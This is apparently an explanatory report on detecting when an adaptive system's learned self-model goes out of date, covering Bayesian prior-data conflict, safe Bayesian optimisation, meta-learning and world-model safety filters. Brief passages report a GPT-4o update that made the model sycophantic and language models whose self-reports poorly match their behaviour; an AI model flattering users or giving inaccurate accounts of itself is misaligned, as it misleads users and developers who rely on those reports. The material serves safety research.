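# How to tell when an AI system's learned self-model is out of date

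## Learned self-models, and how a change leaves them wrong

A self-model is the set of beliefs that an adaptive system has learned about its own body, abilities or behaviour, and that it uses to predict what its actions will do. A belief here is anything the system uses to make those predictions, such as a stored number, a probability distribution or the weights of a neural network, and it implies no awareness. These beliefs come from earlier experience and are not automatically updated when a leg is bent out of shape or a developer trains the system further. A self-model can therefore be accurate when the system learns it and wrong a week later, without any warning.

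The clearest examples come from robotics. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, describe self-models as internal computational models of a physical body that let a robot compare actions without trying each one. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that inferred how its limbs were arranged from its motor commands and tilt readings, then used the result to plan a way of walking. When the experimenters removed part of one leg, the stored model still described a whole leg. A self-model also includes how a robot interprets its sensor readings. The soft robotic wrist in Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, estimates the forces on it from how its actuators have deformed, and after a cut the same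 deformation can correspond to a different force.

A self-model can also be a single number. The flight controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, commands thrust from each motor based on an assumption about how much the motor will deliver. The ratio of delivered to commanded output is the motor's gain. Cheng and Cheng (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Quadrotor Motor Efficiency via Residual Minimization*, write it as an efficiency factor for each motor. At a factor of 1, the drone gets exactly the commanded thrust and turning force. They point out that real efficiency often isn't measured and that heat, ageing, mechanical wear and battery voltage all affect it. Some controllers estimate a similar quantity in flight, including the one in *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026). Its design allows each coefficient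 to differ from its nominal value by up to 20%, partly because voltage fluctuates and partly because the estimate is uncertain.

The third case is a language model's account of its own behaviour, such as a chatbot's estimate of how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Such an account may not be a true self-model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.04. They conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave in general. The account still matters because a developer may rely on it to predict what a particular model will do. It can also go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models (trained them further) on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so each tuned model's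 account partly described the model as it was before tuning.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayesian statistics provides a way to express such a belief and revise it. Suppose a robot has learned, over months of use, that the gain of one of its motors is about 1.0. Its prior is a probability distribution representing its belief about the gain before any new data arrive. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.05, about 95% of the probability lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A gain of 0.6 is eight standard deviations below the mean, so the prior gives values that low almost no probability.

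Now the robot commands the motor and measures the response. Each reading of the gain carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are for each possible value of the gain. A reading of 0.6 is most probable if the gain is 0.6. The same reading is about 61% as probable if the gain is 0.8, and about 14% as probable if it is 1.0. The likelihood doesn't include how plausible each gain was beforehand, which the prior describes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every possible gain and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The resulting belief is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next batch of readings.

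The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of readings to expect if the prior is right. Its variance (squared standard deviation) is the sum of the prior's variance and the noise variance. A single reading should therefore fall around 1.0 with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.2²), or 0.206. Averaging four readings halves the noise's standard deviation, so the average should fall around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.112. If the prior is right, a single reading of 0.6 or lower occurs about one time in forty, and an average of 0.6 or lower over four readings occurs fewer than two times in ten thousand. Formal tests for conflict between prior and data build on this kind of comparison.

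### A motor that has lost 40% of its gain

Suppose damage lowers the gain to 0.6 and the robot takes four readings whose average is exactly the true value, 0.6. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) notes that, with a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.05² = 400. Each reading has a precision of 1/0.2² = 25, so the four together have 100.

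Posterior mean = (400 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.92

Posterior standard deviation = 1 / √500 ≈ 0.045

The readings have moved the estimate a fifth of the way to the true gain. The standard deviation has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.045, so the robot is more certain than it was before the damage, even though the true gain lies seven posterior standard deviations below its estimate.

This can happen because the second formula uses the number of readings and their noise, but not their values. Four readings would have given a standard deviation of 0.045 whether they averaged 1.0, 0.2 or minus 3. A prior is conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, as it does here. In the conjugate normal model with known noise, the posterior narrows by the same amount whether or not the data contradict the prior. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict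 and Agreement*, criticize conjugate priors more generally because updating amounts to averaging, so the conflict disappears into the average and the small variance gives "a false sense of certainty". The estimate of 0.92 also fits neither the prior nor the readings well, since it is 1.6 prior standard deviations below 1.0 and 3.2 standard errors above the average of the readings. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces this kind of poor compromise to the thin tails of the normal distribution, which push the posterior into the region between prior and data.

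Enough new data will eventually bring the estimate close to the true gain. The same 2014 work on prior sample sizes treats a prior as the result of an earlier study with a certain number of observations. Here that number is 400/25 = 16, so the old belief weighs as much as sixteen readings of 1.0, in effect from a different motor. If *n* new readings average 0.6, the estimate is too high by 6.4/(16 + *n*), which is 0.2 after 16 readings and 0.1 after 48. The true gain comes within two posterior standard deviations of the estimate only after 240. A drone that samples its motors hundreds of times a second could collect those in a moment, provided that the noise in successive readings is independent. A robot that learns about its leg only when it takes a step would need much longer. More experience before the change makes the problem worse because it narrows the prior, and a prior with a standard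 deviation of 0.01 weighs as much as 400 readings.

The mistake is in assuming that the old and new readings describe the same motor, not in the arithmetic.

### Other explanations for the same readings

A prior is stale if it was accurate when the system learned it but a change to the system has since made it wrong. Low readings can have other causes, which need different remedies.

One of them is a wrong likelihood. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a wrong likelihood, where no parameter value fits the data well, from a prior-data conflict, where the prior puts its mass in the tails of the likelihood. The damaged motor is a case of conflict, because a gain of 0.6 fits the readings well but the prior nearly rules it out. Compare a motor with a slipping gear that produces readings of 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2.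 These also average 0.6, so the model returns the same posterior as before, 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.045. But every reading lies two noise standard deviations from the average, which is very improbable for any single constant gain. This robot needs a different model of how its motor produces readings, and a new prior would not help. The scatter of the readings around their average reveals the fault without using the prior, which is consistent with the advice of Nott and colleagues that a check on the likelihood should ideally not depend on the prior.

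A low reading is often just ordinary noise. Even with a healthy motor, a robot that took one reading a second and revised its self-model at every reading of 0.6 or below would make about ninety revisions an hour. Noise averages out over repeated readings but the effect of a changed gain doesn't, so four low readings are stronger evidence of a change than one.

If the robot infers the gain from how fast a joint moves, deep mud or a heavier load will lower the readings just as damage would, and four readings from one motor cannot separate these causes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots that keep learning after deployment, distinguishes changes in the world (new objects, environments, tasks and users) from changes in the robot (degraded hardware, drifting sensors, wear, maintenance, a different body shape). This matters because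 walking through mud should not change the robot's belief about its motor. Some changes, such as a low battery, fall between the two. The battery is part of the robot, but the lost gain returns with the next charge.

### Who hears about a change

How long a stale self-model lasts depends a good deal on whether anyone learns that the system has changed, which varies between damage, wear, repair, new tools, new sensors and fine-tuning.

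Severe damage tends to be obvious. In a simulation in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), a quadrotor with one rotor at half effectiveness loses altitude and pitches downward unless an adaptive controller corrects for it. Lesser damage can stay hidden because the controller compensates for it. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew drones with increasingly damaged propeller blades. At 10% damage, the flight path closely followed that of an undamaged drone, so someone watching only the path would have had little reason to worry. At 15%, one of the drones occasionally lost control in demanding conditions. The robot isn't told when it is damaged either, but its self-model can provide evidence. In the humanoids of *Characteristics, Management, and Utilization of Muscles in Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2026), which move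 with artificial muscles, a ruptured muscle shows up as prediction error in the robot's learned body model.

Wear is gradual, so there is no single moment when someone could report it. Soft actuators often last only hours or even minutes of continuous operation, according to Avtges and colleagues, and their properties shift as soon as they do significant work. A model that engineers fit to a new actuator therefore starts to go out of date during the actuator's first job.

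People usually know when a robot has been repaired, but that information may never be added to its self-model. Most repairs to flexible polymers change the part's physical properties, yet Avtges and colleagues note that the field generally doesn't count repair among the situations that require adaptation. A repair can even make an accurate self-model wrong. For example, a robot that has correctly learned a gain of 0.6 has an outdated prior once a mechanic installs a new motor.

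People can know of a repair and still miss what it changed. CAA Kazakhstan's *The Portuguese Aviation Accidents Prevention and Investigation Department (GPIAAF) have completed investigation* (2020) describes the flight of an Air Astana Embraer 190 in November 2018, after maintenance in Portugal had reversed the cables to its ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. An alert appeared during the maintenance, but neither eleven days of troubleshooting nor the control check before departure found the reversal. In the air, the crew got continuous alerts about the aircraft's abnormal attitude but no indication of a malfunction. They landed safely after two failed approaches. In this case, it was the pilots who had an outdated belief about what the aircraft would do when they moved the controls.

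Picking up a new tool is usually a known change, because the robot issued the command itself. The tool's weight and length may still be unknown, and Bongard, Zykov and Lipson list grasping a new tool among the changes to its own body that a future machine might detect. The simplest case is when builders deliberately add a muscle to a musculoskeletal humanoid. They construct a larger body model, copy over the old model's weights and let the robot learn the new muscle's part through random movements.

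Carmakers require calibration whenever a repairer removes a sensor and then replaces or reinstalls it, according to *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Repair shops should therefore know when calibration is needed. Even so, about half of the nearly 500 drivers in the institute's survey had trouble with their crash-avoidance features after a repair, and about two-thirds did when the job involved a new windshield. Drivers whose repairs included calibration reported more problems than the rest. IIHS takes this as a sign that shops struggle with the procedure, but the jobs that need calibration may simply be harder. Only some cars can alert the driver that something is wrong.

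Developers know when they fine-tune a model, but users may not be told. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. It misjudged the change in behaviour, though most of its evaluations before launch had looked good. The model itself may also receive no description of a change. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model to leave five ingredients out of its recipes, using prompts that never mentioned the rule. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but the model became worse at naming the banned ingredients when asked.

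A notice of a change, such as a log entry that reads "motor replaced", gives a system good reason to distrust its old prior, but the system still has to measure the new motor's gain. Without a notice, its only evidence of the change is the mismatch between its predictions and its observations.

Finding a stale self-model starts with assessing the consequences of acting on it, which determine how much checking is justified. The next steps are to choose which signals to monitor, test new data against the old prior, and measure how far the system's conclusions depend on that prior. A system in operation also needs a way to detect a change soon after it happens. Once an alarm is raised, the task is to find what changed and decide what to do. Language models need separate treatment because their self-reports come as text, and only a fresh measurement of behaviour after fine-tuning can show whether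 those reports still hold. The final step is to weigh the strength of the evidence for all these methods.

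## What acting on a wrong prior costs

A stale prior does harm only when it changes what the system does. Suppose the robot with the damaged motor can walk in two ways. The first gait relies on the motor and earns a reward equal to the motor's gain, which was 1.0 before the damage and is 0.6 now. The second gait hardly uses the motor and earns 0.8 in either case, so the first is better only when the gain is above 0.8. If the gain had fallen only to 0.85, a robot that still expected 1.0 would be right to pick the first gait and would lose nothing. With the gain at 0.6, it loses 0.2 every time it picks the first gait.

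An engineer can use this to decide how sensitive a test needs to be. For this robot, a test must catch drops below 0.8 but can miss smaller ones. How quickly it must catch the larger drops depends on how many decisions the robot would otherwise make with the old belief, and on whether any could cause irreversible damage.

### Lost reward

Thompson sampling is a common way to choose actions under uncertainty. At each step, the system draws one possible state of the world at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that state were the true one, observes the reward and updates. A wide posterior produces varied draws, so the system tries different actions. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike and the system settles on one action. If the system starts with a narrow, out-of-date prior, it settles on an action before it has observed any rewards.

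With its old prior (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.05), the robot picks the second gait only if it draws a gain below 0.8, which happens about three times in 100,000. Each use of the first gait gives one reading of the gain. If every reading is exactly 0.6, the chance of picking the second gait rises to 0.4% after four readings and 8% after nine. In about four out of five episodes, the robot would make ten decisions and never try the better gait. On average, it would lose about 2 of the 8 it would have earned with a prior centred on 0.6.

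Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a general limit on this kind of loss:

Loss ≤ 2 × H² × TV × B

The loss is the difference in expected total reward between Thompson sampling with the right prior and with the wrong one, averaged over situations drawn from the right prior. After a change, the right prior is the one a well-informed system would now hold. H is the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. B is the reward range, the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors that don't overlap.

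The proof compares two copies of the system in the same situation, one with the correct prior and one with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling chooses an action from a single posterior draw, so if both copies have the same history, their probabilities of choosing any action differ by at most the distance between their posteriors. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this distance, averaged over the histories that the copy with the correct prior produces, is at most twice the distance between the priors. This holds because both copies assign the same probability to a history in any given situation and differ only in the probabilities they assign to situations. Each step therefore adds at most 2 × TV to the probability that the copies have diverged, for a total of at most 2 × H × TV. Once they diverge, the copy with the wrong prior can lose at most B on each of H steps. Multiplying this maximum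 loss, B × H, by the maximum probability of diverging gives the bound.

No proof could remove the H² in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed a case where the loss is nearly H² × TV / 2 when B is 1, a quarter of the upper limit. In this case, one of many ordinary actions gives a reward of almost 1 and the others give almost nothing. A special action has a small probability ε of being the best, with a reward of 1. Otherwise it gives very little, but the exact amount shows which ordinary action is the good one. The system with the right prior tries the special action with probability of about ε at each step, in case it is the best. Whatever it finds, it collects nearly full reward from then on. The wrong prior is only ε away from the right one, but it rules out that the special action could be best, so the system never tries it and has to guess among the others.

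They call this prior "rather contrived". It needs rewards without noise, many more actions than steps, and an ε much smaller than 1/H. The example proves that a small error in the prior can reduce reward by that much, but not that the error from a typical worn motor would.

For most stale self-models, the bound is too loose to be useful. No system can lose more than H × B in an episode, and the bound reaches that maximum when the distance between priors is only 1/(2H). With ten decisions and a reward range of 1, it reaches the maximum loss of ten units at a distance of 0.05. With a hundred decisions, it reaches the maximum at 0.005. For two normal priors with the motor's standard deviation of 0.05, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.006, which is far smaller than any damage worth detecting. The distance between the priors centred on 1.0 and 0.6 is 0.9999.

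Normal distributions have no hard limits, so strictly they need a second version of the bound, which replaces B with a term for the spread of the prior. Applied to the two gaits, that version allows a loss of about 179 in an episode worth 8, while the actual expected loss is about 2. The gap is partly because the proof doesn't account for learning. It counts the full disagreement at every step, however many readings the system has taken. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long horizon, Bayesian methods should recover as long as the prior gives the truth at least some probability. The bound can confirm that a very small error in the prior is harmless in a short task. To find the loss from a larger error, an engineer has to assume a particular change and work out which decisions it would make worse, as in the example.

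The bound also weakens as a method draws more posterior samples for each decision. It grows in proportion to the number of samples, and methods that plan a step ahead may need thousands. For some methods no such bound exists. For example, if a system takes a particular action whenever its prior gives that action any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change the system's behaviour.

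A prior can also be wrong about how quantities vary together. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated episodes of ten decisions among six actions, whose rewards were strongly correlated within two groups of three. One system learned the average rewards from earlier episodes but treated the actions as independent. Its performance levelled off well below that of a system that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory episodes, the second system performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior, not counting reward lost during exploration. A robot with several motors on one battery could have the same problem. If it treats the motors' gains as unrelated, it won't use a low reading from one motor to revise its estimates for the others.

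### Safety limits

Average loss is the wrong measure when one bad action can break a robot. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for a system's best settings and is designed to avoid testing unsafe ones. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. A setting counts as safe if its performance is above a fixed threshold, which the algorithm has to predict before testing the setting.

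SafeOpt models performance with a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions, in this case the function that gives the performance at each setting. The prior depends mainly on a kernel, a formula for how closely the performance at two settings should agree given the distance between them. The kernel's length scale determines how far apart two settings can be before measuring one gives little information about the other. After some measurements, the Gaussian process gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. SafeOpt draws a band β standard deviations either side of the estimate and treats the bottom of the band as the worst plausible performance.

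The search begins from a few settings that the engineer knows to be safe. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which performance can change as the setting changes. To check a new setting, it takes the bottom of the band at a setting already classed as safe and subtracts the most that performance could fall between the two. It accepts the new setting if the result is still above the threshold. It then tests the setting with the widest band among the accepted settings that might be the best or might help extend the safe region.

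The method relies on the band containing the true function at all settings throughout the run. A formula for β guarantees this with a chosen probability, but it requires the right kernel and an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged than expected under the kernel. Users rarely have such a limit and often set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

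Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured what happens then in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. With the valid formula, they allowed a 1% probability of failure. The results below include LoSBO, their proposed replacement. Final performance is the improvement over the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved, as a share of the improvement possible.

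| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

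With β fixed at 2, the algorithm broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The kernel and the Lipschitz constant were both correct, but the assumption that two standard deviations make a wide enough band was wrong. A band of that width has about a 95% chance of covering the function at a single setting if the Gaussian process is right, but SafeOpt needs it to cover every setting at every step. In a separate check with 10,000 data sets per function, the band missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This large spread suggests the band failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

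The second failure came from a wrong input to a valid formula. Fiedler and colleagues ran the algorithm with an upper bound of 2.5 on the norm when the true norm was 10, so its calculations assumed a function that varied less than the real one. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The average over all functions was below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. A damaged robot is also a single case, so the low average doesn't protect it if its new behaviour resembles the worst function.

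The kernel can be wrong too. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long, so it used results at one setting to predict performance at settings too far away. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both figures can't be right, since an average can't exceed the maximum, but either is far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance. Using the wrong family of kernel with the right length scale hardly changed the results. These findings suggest that, after a change, it is more important to check SafeOpt's length scale than the kernel's exact form.

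Setting a cautious limit on the norm can prevent the algorithm from starting. With the correct limit there were no violations, but 30% of runs never started because the band was too wide for the algorithm to accept any new setting. Doubling the limit raised that share to 68%. It is also unclear what a cautious value would be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable limit on the norm from the knowledge they usually have.

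### What the repairs assume instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, decides which settings are safe without using the Gaussian process. It takes a measurement, subtracts the largest possible measurement error, and then subtracts the most that performance could fall between the measured setting and the new one. Suppose a robot measures a performance of 0.9 at some setting, the error is at most 0.1, and the safety threshold is 0.5. If performance can change by at most 0.2 per unit of the setting, everything within (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.5 units is safe. The Gaussian process still selects which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel slows the search but doesn't make it unsafe.

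This guarantee is certain, not probabilistic, as long as the starting settings are safe and both limits are correct. Engineers can relate a maximum slope and a maximum error to physical knowledge or a detailed simulation much more easily than they can a norm. But in the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real robot. Damage can also make the slope limit out of date. If a loose joint doubles the slope to 0.4, the safe distance shrinks to 0.75 units, but the algorithm will keep accepting settings up to twice that far away.

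Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, take a different approach. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, assumes nothing about the shape of the function, but it permits some violations. The user chooses a tolerable rate. With a rate of 10% over 50 trials, up to five trials may be unsafe. The method keeps a running score of how far the violations exceed a target somewhat below that rate:

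New score = old score + step size × (outcome − target rate)

The outcome is 1 if the last trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. A higher score raises β, which widens the band and makes the method more cautious. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the method allows only the settings the engineer knew to be safe at the start. Safe trials then bring the score down, so the total number of violations stays within the limit.

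Zhang and colleagues' method requires feedback on whether each trial was safe, rather than a known slope or norm. If that feedback is exact, the limit on violations always holds. If it is noisy, the method also requires knowing how often large errors occur, and the limit holds with a chosen probability. The method makes sense where a violation means a stumble or an uncomfortable ride, but not where the first violation destroys the robot.

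SafeOpt and LoSBO also have a problem if the function changes partway through a search, because both assume that it stays fixed. In the versions that Fiedler and colleagues tested, the set of safe settings can only grow, so a setting accepted before the damage stays accepted whatever new measurements show. SAFE-BOCP recalculates its safe set after every trial, and its proof relies only on the record of violations and the safety of the starting settings. Its guarantee should therefore survive a change in the function if those starting settings are still safe. None of the three methods checks whether they are. If a robot has just lost part of a leg, settings that were known to be safe for its old body may not be safe now.

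### Acting before there is time to adapt

A system trained by meta-learning can still act on a stale prior. Meta-learning trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data, and a system that has practised with many bodies should quickly recognise a changed one. But it has to act to collect the data it adapts to, and its first actions rely on the prior from training.

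PEARL, a widely used method of this type, summarises the current task in a set of numbers called the context. One network infers the context from recent experience and passes it to the policy, the rule that selects actions. Before it has any experience, PEARL draws the context at random from a fixed normal distribution. The policy is rewarded in training for its actions with an inferred context, so it isn't trained to behave safely with a random one.

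Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, measured the consequences in simulation. The meta-reinforcement learning algorithm PEARL adapted very quickly, and almost all of its failures happened before it adapted. It put a two-legged walker into an unhealthy pose, such as a fall, 60.7% of the time before adapting, 2.9% after one trajectory of experience and 0.7% after three. For a four-legged robot, the rate fell from 33.3% to about zero after one trajectory. A car merging onto a highway crashed in 27.48% of attempts before adapting and 0.86% after one trajectory.

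Their modified version, PEARL+, also rewards the policy for doing well with a random context. It reduced the rates before adaptation to about zero for both robots and 0.04% for the car. The figure for the car is uncertain, because other runs in the same work gave 0.86% and 2.5%, both above the 0.1% that Wen and colleagues set as their criterion for safety. The extra reward also needs careful weighting. When they made it too strong, the car rarely crashed before adapting but crashed in 11.8% of attempts afterwards, because the policy no longer made good use of what it learned about the task.

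These tests varied the robots' walking speed and direction and the traffic around the car, all within the range of the training tasks, and none included a fault. They show how a meta-learned system can behave before it has identified which familiar task it faces. Its behavior could be worse on an unfamiliar task.

An abrupt change can cause the same trouble in an experienced system. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) introduces TRIO, a method that tracks how a hidden quantity changes between episodes and uses the predicted value as its next prior. In one simulation, TRIO plays minigolf on a course whose friction gradually rises from about 0.31 to 0.71 until a repair suddenly brings it back down. TRIO follows the gradual rise well, but after the repair it still predicts high friction and hits the ball too hard, recovering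 within a few episodes. With constant deceleration, a stroke that suits a friction of 0.71 sends the ball about 2.3 times as far at 0.31. Going past the hole loses 100 points, while stopping short loses only 1, so the harm from a wrong prior depends heavily on the direction of the error.

Poiani and colleagues also tested a version of TRIO that uses Thompson sampling. It trained with the true friction as an input, so it never had to allow for errors in a friction estimate. When friction was low, even negligible errors led to what they call "catastrophic behaviors", again by overshooting the hole. The main version, which receives the uncertainty along with the estimate, avoided most of this. A Thompson sampler acts as if each draw were the true value, which works poorly when the penalty for an error in one direction is a hundred times larger than in the other.

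Poiani and colleagues address wrong priors by including them in training. For each practice task, TRIO collects one set of experience with the correct prior and another with a deliberately wrong one. The network that infers the hidden quantity learns from both sets, while the policy learns only from the first. This is meant to teach the network to correct a wrong prior instead of passing it on to the policy. They report that this improved performance but give no figures.

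That training covers wrong priors about familiar tasks, but a fault outside the training range is a different problem, as in-context learning shows. An in-context learner is a network that adapts by taking recent observations as part of its input, while its weights stay fixed. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats such a network as an implicit Bayesian predictor whose prior is the range of environments in its training data. If that description were exact, no amount of data could lead the network to a value that its training excluded, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior probability of zero.

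Suppose the training data included motors with gains spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and the real gain drops to 0.6. With the same reading noise as before, an ideal Bayesian learner given 100 readings averaging 0.6 would estimate a gain of 0.802, with a standard deviation of 0.002. It becomes almost certain of the nearest value its training allowed, whereas the estimate under the earlier example's normal prior approached the true gain as readings accumulated. A real network is only approximately Bayesian, and its training doesn't determine how it responds to readings this far outside its training data, so it could do better or worse.

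Poiani and colleagues tested TRIO slightly outside its training range. In their third minigolf sequence, friction rises to about 2.2, above the training maximum of 2.0, and TRIO still outperformed the other methods. But that is only 10% above the maximum, and friction that is higher than expected brings the smaller penalty, because the ball stops short and the player loses 1 point instead of 100. A motor at 0.6 in a system trained on 0.8 to 1.2 would be a much harder test.

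## Choosing what to monitor

An engineer can monitor five main signals for early warning of a stale self-model. A record of modifications is a maintenance log or a list of fine-tuning runs. Prediction error is the gap between what the self-model forecast and what the sensors then measured. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among forecasts from several models trained on the same data. Value consistency applies to systems that score how good or safe their situation is, and measures whether successive scores are consistent with each other. Task performance is the system's success rate, speed or reward. For language models, self-reports are a sixth signal.

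| Signal | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of modifications | Staff time, and a way to feed the record to the system | Repairs, new parts and fine-tuning, before the system acts | Damage, wear, and the size of any change |
| Prediction error | A reliable measurement of each outcome | Changes in the results of actions the system takes | Faults in parts it isn't using |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several extra networks | Unfamiliar states and actions, before the system acts | Familiar actions that now have different results |
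| Value consistency | Little, if the system already scores its situation | Scores that turn out too optimistic one step later | Errors that successive scores share |
| Task performance | Little, since most operators measure it anyway | Changes large enough to spoil the result | Changes that the controller compensates for |

A record can be available before the robot first moves, so it is worth keeping even though it is often incomplete. The pilots of the Air Astana jet, for example, knew about the maintenance but not about the reversed cables. For anything the record leaves out, the choice is mostly between signals that compare a forecast with its outcome and signals that don't.

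### Why models can agree and all be wrong

Suppose an engineer trains five networks on data from the healthy motor, each from a different random start, and they learn gains of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. For a command of 0.5, they forecast outputs between 0.49 and 0.51. The motor then loses 40% of its gain and delivers 0.3. The forecasts don't change, because they depend only on the robot's current state and the command, which are the same as before. The networks still differ by at most 0.02, but all of them are wrong by about 0.2. Adding networks wouldn't reveal the error, and more data from before the damage would only bring the forecasts closer together.

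Disagreement between the networks is informative where training data are sparse, because few examples there push the networks toward the same answer. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, hypothesize that the errors of generative world models concentrate in such regions. Damage can move a robot into one of these regions, for example if a weak leg tips it into a posture that never occurred in training. Disagreement might then rise, but only as a side effect of the damage.

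Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can fade even in unfamiliar situations. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a common type of world model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and forecasts how it will change. They started forecasts from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and ran them 50 steps ahead without new observations. Disagreement among five networks started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The forecasts seem to have drifted towards familiar latent states, where the networks agreed. The model also overestimated the rewards. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a driving system's world model lost track of obstacles in its forecasts, and ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting them, where guessing scores 0.5.

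The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the engineering term common-mode failure for the risk that components with shared data or representations fail together. It also points out that a model's evaluation of another system is only useful if the two are sufficiently independent. Five networks all trained on the old motor aren't independent enough, but a fresh measurement of the motor's output comes much closer.

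### A safety filter and its two warning signals

Cao and Bansal compared three of these signals in robots where a late warning means a collision or a spill (*When World Models Lie*, 2026). They built on a latent safety filter that stopped a robot arm from spilling Skittles out of an open bag (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025).

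The filter's world model has an encoder, which infers the current latent state from camera images, and a dynamics model, which forecasts the next latent state for a given action. A separate network, the value function, gives each latent state a safety value, which is the smallest safety margin the robot would reach from there if it always took the safest action available. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter forecasts the next latent state and computes its safety value. If the value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. The value function learns from futures the world model generates, so it inherits the world model's errors.

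*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a version called UNISafe, which adds ensemble disagreement. UNISafe pools the forecasts of several networks, measures the entropy (spread) of the pool, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The result is zero when the forecasts are identical, however noisy each one is, so ordinary randomness doesn't count as disagreement. UNISafe treats any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure to avoid, and sets the threshold from nominal data, recorded while the system was known to be unchanged.

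UNISafe works well for gaps in the training data, the problem it was designed for. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 random starts of a simulated task in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. Unfinished attempts rose from 1% with the plain filter to 8% with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a transition can count as familiar and still be predicted wrongly, and they assume that no unknown disturbance appears during operation.

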